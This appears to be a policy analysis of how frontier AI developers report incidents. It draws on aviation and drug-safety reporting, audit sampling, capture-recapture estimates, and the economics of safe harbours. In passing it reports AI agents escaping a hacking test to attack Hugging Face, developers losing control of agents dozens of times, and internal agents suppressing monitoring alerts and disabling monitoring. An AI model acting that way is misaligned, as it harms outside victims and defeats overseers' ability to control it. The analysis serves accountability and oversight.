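Arnold and Llerena want a federal body of this kind for serious AI incidents, with the power to compel evidence and work with experts such as METR. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that no government agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise. Such a body could have set its own dates for the Hugging Face case, starting in May, and questioned the people who gave the June 27 advice.

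The comparison with aviation has limits. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, whereas a board for AI would depend on someone noticing and reporting the incident. Aviation investigations also often take a year or more, and in that time an AI developer may replace the model involved several times. METR estimates that a full investigation of an AI incident would take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower account first, much as accident boards issue preliminary findings.

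### Decisions that an audit can find

An accident board starts work after something has gone wrong, but an auditor can also examine decisions that did no visible harm and that no incident law would require a company to report. If an auditor had reviewed OpenAI's alerts in early July, before the break-in, they could have learned from the file on the port sweep who advised letting the test continue and whether company rules allowed it. They could have asked the same questions about the July 7 restart.

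Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose a developer handles 400 serious alerts in a year, its staff wrongly dismiss 10 of them, and the auditor examines 60 at random. The auditor has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If staff wrongly dismissed only one alert, the chance of finding it is 15%. An auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on alerts that staff closed without stopping anything.

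An annual audit is mainly useful for finding bad habits, such as letting on-call staff continue a test without asking anyone senior, before they lead to something worse. It would rarely come in time to stop a particular break-in. It also depends on staff writing down their reasons at the time, because an auditor who arrives ten months later can learn little about a decision made in a phone call that nobody remembers.

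Another weakness of the Illinois audit is that it measures developers largely against frameworks they wrote themselves. If a company's framework requires a senior manager's approval to continue a test after agents misuse a company server, the auditor can report that a team continued without asking for it. But if the framework only commits the company to responding "appropriately", the auditor may have to record the same decision as compliant.

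## How much goes unreported and what makes reports candid

Auditors could estimate what share of incidents goes unreported by searching a random sample of a developer's files for incidents and checking whether the developer reported each one. Nobody seems to have done this for frontier AI, but medical researchers have been doing something similar for decades.

### Drug reactions that nobody reported

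When doctors suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient, they can report this adverse drug reaction to a national authority. To measure how many reactions go unreported, researchers search intensively for reactions in one group of patients and then check which ones had been reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%.

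Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In studies that looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The study counted 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, however, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

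García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review found a strong link between underreporting and what health workers know and believe about reporting. Training might therefore be a fairly easy way to reduce underreporting.

The 94% figure for doctors doesn't transfer to AI. Doctors report on somebody else's product, between patients, and often can't be sure the drug caused the harm. A frontier developer has logs and lawyers, so it should be able to do much better. But it also has to report on its own product, so manufacturers are a closer comparison than doctors.

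Legal duties get manufacturers to file reports, but don't guarantee that the reports are candid. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that makers of medical devices, who have such a duty, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

### Why pilots report to NASA

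On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in May 1975 with a voluntary reporting programme. It promised pilots and controllers immunity from disciplinary action if they reported promptly, with exceptions that included accidents, crimes and gross negligence, according to the FAA chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2008). Linda Connell, who later ran the programme's successor, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the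 FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them.

NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in April 1976, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System soon averaged about 400 reports a month. The two schemes were only a year apart, served the same industry and both offered immunity, so who received the reports probably mattered a great deal. The strength of the immunity may also have played a part, because Connell says officials insisted on very strong immunity for the second scheme.

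According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clarify something. They return the part with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroy the original. A pilot who reports gets two kinds of protection. The first, set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the regulator from using the report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes.

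The second protection applies if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

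The words "should have known" would be useful in an AI law because they would make it much harder for a developer to deny having discovered a problem on the grounds that its researchers' warnings never reached its managers.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Connell says about 42% of the reports involve no broken rules, so immunity isn't the only reason people use the system.

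### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and healthcare. They call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would work for AI. NASA also runs a version of it for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

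AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes.

Anonymity would be a bigger problem. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, about 69% of them from pilots. Its public records replace the name of the airport with "ZZZ", so a report about a confusing runway sign could have come from any of thousands of people. But a report that hundreds of AI agents had escaped from a hacking test and attacked another company would identify the developer at once, even with every name removed.

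The FAA's promise is also valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences. AI researchers have no licence to lose and mostly have their employer to fear, so a confidential scheme for AI staff would need to work much like whistleblower protection. A company that reports on itself has more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, over which a regulator has little control.

### What public incident databases count

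The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of AI failures. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors filter them before publication. Wei and Heim found that most of the database's top contributors came from civil society. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news stories for incidents and classifies them.

Such collections help show what kinds of harm occur, but readers can learn very little from their totals about frontier developers' conduct. Most of the harm they record, such as deepfakes and financial scams, comes from products already in public use, whoever made them. A port sweep inside OpenAI's network would appear only if somebody published it.

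What counts as one incident is also unclear. The Hugging Face breach could be one incident or several hundred, depending on whether an editor counts the attack as a whole or each agent separately. The same problem applies to Anthropic's 20 visa applications.

Even a very good reporting system's totals need careful interpretation. NASA received 107,879 aviation reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. Reports fell because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, not because flying had become safer.

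At least one comparison suggests that public totals leave out many incidents. OpenAI alone told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, while Manifold's ledger of publicly reported cases lists 59 for the whole industry. The definitions differ, however, since the ledger counts cases of harm and many of OpenAI's cases may have caused none.

### Estimating what both channels miss

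The overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a company logs 40 incidents, outsiders find 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the company's 40, or 25%. If they also found 25% of all incidents, their 25 finds imply a total of

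40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, so 45 remain unseen. These numbers are invented, and the method relies on four assumptions:

1. Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
2. Someone can tell when two records describe the same incident.
3. Finding an incident through one channel doesn't make the other channel more or less likely to find it.
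4. At least one channel has the same chance of catching every incident.

The last two are the hardest to satisfy, because both channels tend to pick up the same conspicuous cases. The table shows how badly this can distort the result.

| Type of incident | True number | Company logs | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Quiet | 325 | 25 | 13 | 1 |
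| All | 345 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

An overseer would see the same 40, 25 and 10 as before and again estimate 100 incidents, although the true number is 345. Nine of the ten matches come from the conspicuous cases, which makes both channels seem much better at catching incidents than they are. Estimating the two types separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for quiet incidents then depends on a single match and would halve if there were two.

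In drug safety, *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) set British hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction against voluntary reports. Here too, reactions were generally underreported, though fatal ones seemed to be less so.

The lists from 2026 were also far from independent. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had made a public disclosure, and researchers found more of OpenAI's agents by starting from those the company had confirmed. Such influence tends to put the same incidents on both lists and make the estimate too low.

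Incidents that stay inside a company's network can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Outsiders can't find them, so they add to the company's list without adding matches. This error occurs if the company is better at spotting trouble on its own servers than on other people's, as OpenAI was in July.

Chance also affects the estimate when the overlap is small. With 7 matches instead of 10, the estimate would be 143, and with 13 it would be 77. An overseer could reasonably use the method to tell whether the unseen incidents number in the tens or the hundreds, but not to rank developers. The overseer also needs the company's own list, with enough detail to match the cases.

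### When reporting pays

A developer that finds an incident nobody else knows about has to decide whether to report it. Let R be the cost of reporting, q the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and H the cost if it comes out after the company has hidden it. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

R < qH,

or, put another way, if q is greater than R/H.

Liability for the incident itself is part of both R and H. A company that reports the incident is certain to pay it, while a company that stays silent pays only if someone finds out. Suppose the incident would cost $20 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost business, and hiding it would add a $1 million fine, the most California can charge for failing to report. Then R is $20 million and H is $21 million. These and the other amounts in the table are illustrative.

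| Cost of reporting (R) | Cost if exposed (H) | Reporting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $21 million | 95% |
| $5 million | $21 million | 24% |
| $20 million | $80 million | 25% |

In the first row, the company should report only if it is almost certain to get caught. If the cost of reporting falls to $5 million or the cost of exposure rises to $80 million, it should report even when the chance of getting caught is much lower. In the earlier example, outsiders found 25% of the incidents that the company had logged. If the company used that figure as q, it would narrowly favor reporting in the second row and be indifferent in the third.

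The chance of exposure, q, varies widely from one fact to another. A victim's logs may reveal a break-in, but whether advice to let a test continue comes to light depends almost entirely on employees and auditors.

The inequality leaves out a lot. Many employees care about safety for its own sake, and a company that reports may gain trust or get help with a fix, which lowers R. Reporting one incident can also lead investigators to others. Nobody inside the company knows the three numbers, and the people who decide whether to report may be protecting their own jobs. A company can also file an accurate but useless report, which counts as full disclosure under the formula.

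The most serious omission is detection. If reporting each incident it finds will cost a company $20 million, the company has a reason to look less carefully. Companies required to report incidents therefore also need to be required to monitor for them.

### California's lawsuit and the cost of reporting

California's November 16, 2026, lawsuit against OpenAI gives other developers some idea of what R might include. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta used OpenAI's own count of its losses of control against the company, calling the Hugging Face attack only one of 80 known incidents.

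Bonta's complaint also cites two findings that OpenAI chose to publish, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous.

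The fines may be a small part of the cost. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, that would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI's statements misled. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how it works. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of either, and that uncertainty is itself a disadvantage for a cautious company.

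But the suit also raises H. It accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and says the true extent of the problem is unknown because the company was not transparent. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI describes its efforts as transparent, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

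Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. This request may raise q a little. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The suit's net effect on candor depends on which lesson developers draw from it. On September 16 OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, and California sued it two months later. Developers that have disclosed less may feel that they chose well, but they may not be safe either. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The suit is less than three weeks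 old, so there is no evidence yet of whether it has made anyone more or less candid.

### GovAI's remedies

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations. Two, independent investigations and better attribution, would mainly raise the chance of exposure. The other five would change what developers have to report, what records they keep and what happens afterwards.

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, and the experience of other industries supports this. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a law limited to major harm would have missed more than 99% of them. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing, and the federal government now has a voluntary channel for near misses, but companies don't have to take part in either.

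The definition of a reportable incident would have to leave developers little room to argue that an event falls outside it. Some American states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then didn't disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A test such as "an agent crossed a limit its operator had set" would be harder to dispute than California's "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers should also have to state on the form who knew and what they decided, so that a report can't leave out decisions like the advice of June 27.

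**Covering incidents during training, testing and internal use** is probably the most valuable of the five, because most of the incidents of 2026 happened at those stages. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A law that applies only from release leaves out the period when the developer knows least about the model. Developers could fairly ask for confidentiality, since such a report might reveal an unannounced product.

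GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must keep. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records. A tougher duty to report could make this worse. A retention rule takes away that option and raises q, because an auditor can still find the incident years later.

The rule would need to cover all agents' transcripts, including those where nobody has noticed a problem yet. Anthropic took about 13 months to find its oldest visa applications, so a company that deleted transcripts after a year would never have found them. Storage would cost money, and some transcripts contain users' private data, but neither problem seems large for tests and training runs. Companies also need to keep records of decisions, such as staff messages about whether to stop a run.

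GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and wants someone to check that they do it and that the lessons reach other companies. The 1974 crash is a good argument for this. According to NASA's history, United shared its near miss only with its own pilots, but Connell says the airline also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information". If Connell is right, the regulator received a report before the crash killed 92 people, but no action followed.

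NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but its alerts often get results because they go to someone who can. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a confusing marking near a runway. Follow-up also keeps reports coming, since people stop using a system they think achieves nothing, as some of the railways did. Follow-up needs skilled staff and a clear power to question developers, which California's emergency office lacks.

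GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Of the remedies in the brief, this one lowers R most directly. Some evidence suggests that such protection works on individuals. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting AI developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

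### Whether safe harbours shield negligence

A developer could run a dangerous test without safeguards, let its agents attack somebody, and escape punishment by reporting the attack promptly. A developer that expected this would spend less on preventing the attack. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a framework's other obligations.

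The exclusions in aviation's reporting schemes partly address this. The 1975 scheme did not protect gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the current one does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. An AI safe harbour could likewise exclude reckless conduct and severe harm. It could also restrict only the regulator's actions, so victims could still sue for their losses.

However, copying the aviation rule word for word would be a mistake, because it protects both the report and any information derived from it. Investigators can often learn about an unsafe flight from radar, other crews or the control tower, but most of the evidence about an AI incident is in the developer's own logs. Under the aviation rule, a developer could protect all of that evidence by reporting the incident first. A narrower rule would protect only the report and leave the logs and internal messages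 open to subpoena.

The inequality suggests another reply. If R is $20 million, H is $21 million and the chance of exposure is 25%, a company does better to stay silent, at an average cost of $5.25 million. If a safe harbour cuts R to $5 million, the company does better to report and pay that amount. On these figures, most of the liability that the safe harbour gives up would not have been collected anyway, so the company has almost as much reason to prevent the incident as before. The overseer now learns about every such incident that the company finds, instead of a quarter of them.

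This stops being true when exposure is likely. If the chance of exposure is 80%, silence would cost $16.8 million on average, so the same safe harbour would be worth almost $12 million to a careless company. The protection should therefore apply only if the report arrives before the authority, the victim or the press knows about the incident. OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 would not have qualified, because Hugging Face had already published news of the break-in, but a notice to Australia about the Medicare breach in mid-August would have qualified.

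IAPS also suggests an alternative that waives no liability. Developers would pay a large deposit when they join the scheme and get it back in stages for reporting in good faith. If hiding an incident meant losing the rest of the deposit, H would rise. At a 25% chance of exposure, reporting a $20 million incident would pay only if the company stood to lose at least $59 million of its deposit. The largest developers could afford that, but smaller ones might not be able to.

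A safe harbour would also have to deal with bad decisions. Aviation's safe harbour covers only inadvertent violations, and the advice of June 27 was deliberate, even though nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face. If an AI scheme protected accidents but not honest misjudgements, developers would report what their agents did but not what their staff had decided. A pilot scheme could cover decisions that staff made in good faith and exclude those in which they knowingly accepted a serious risk to outsiders. Telling the two apart would require the internal messages, which is another reason to make developers keep them.
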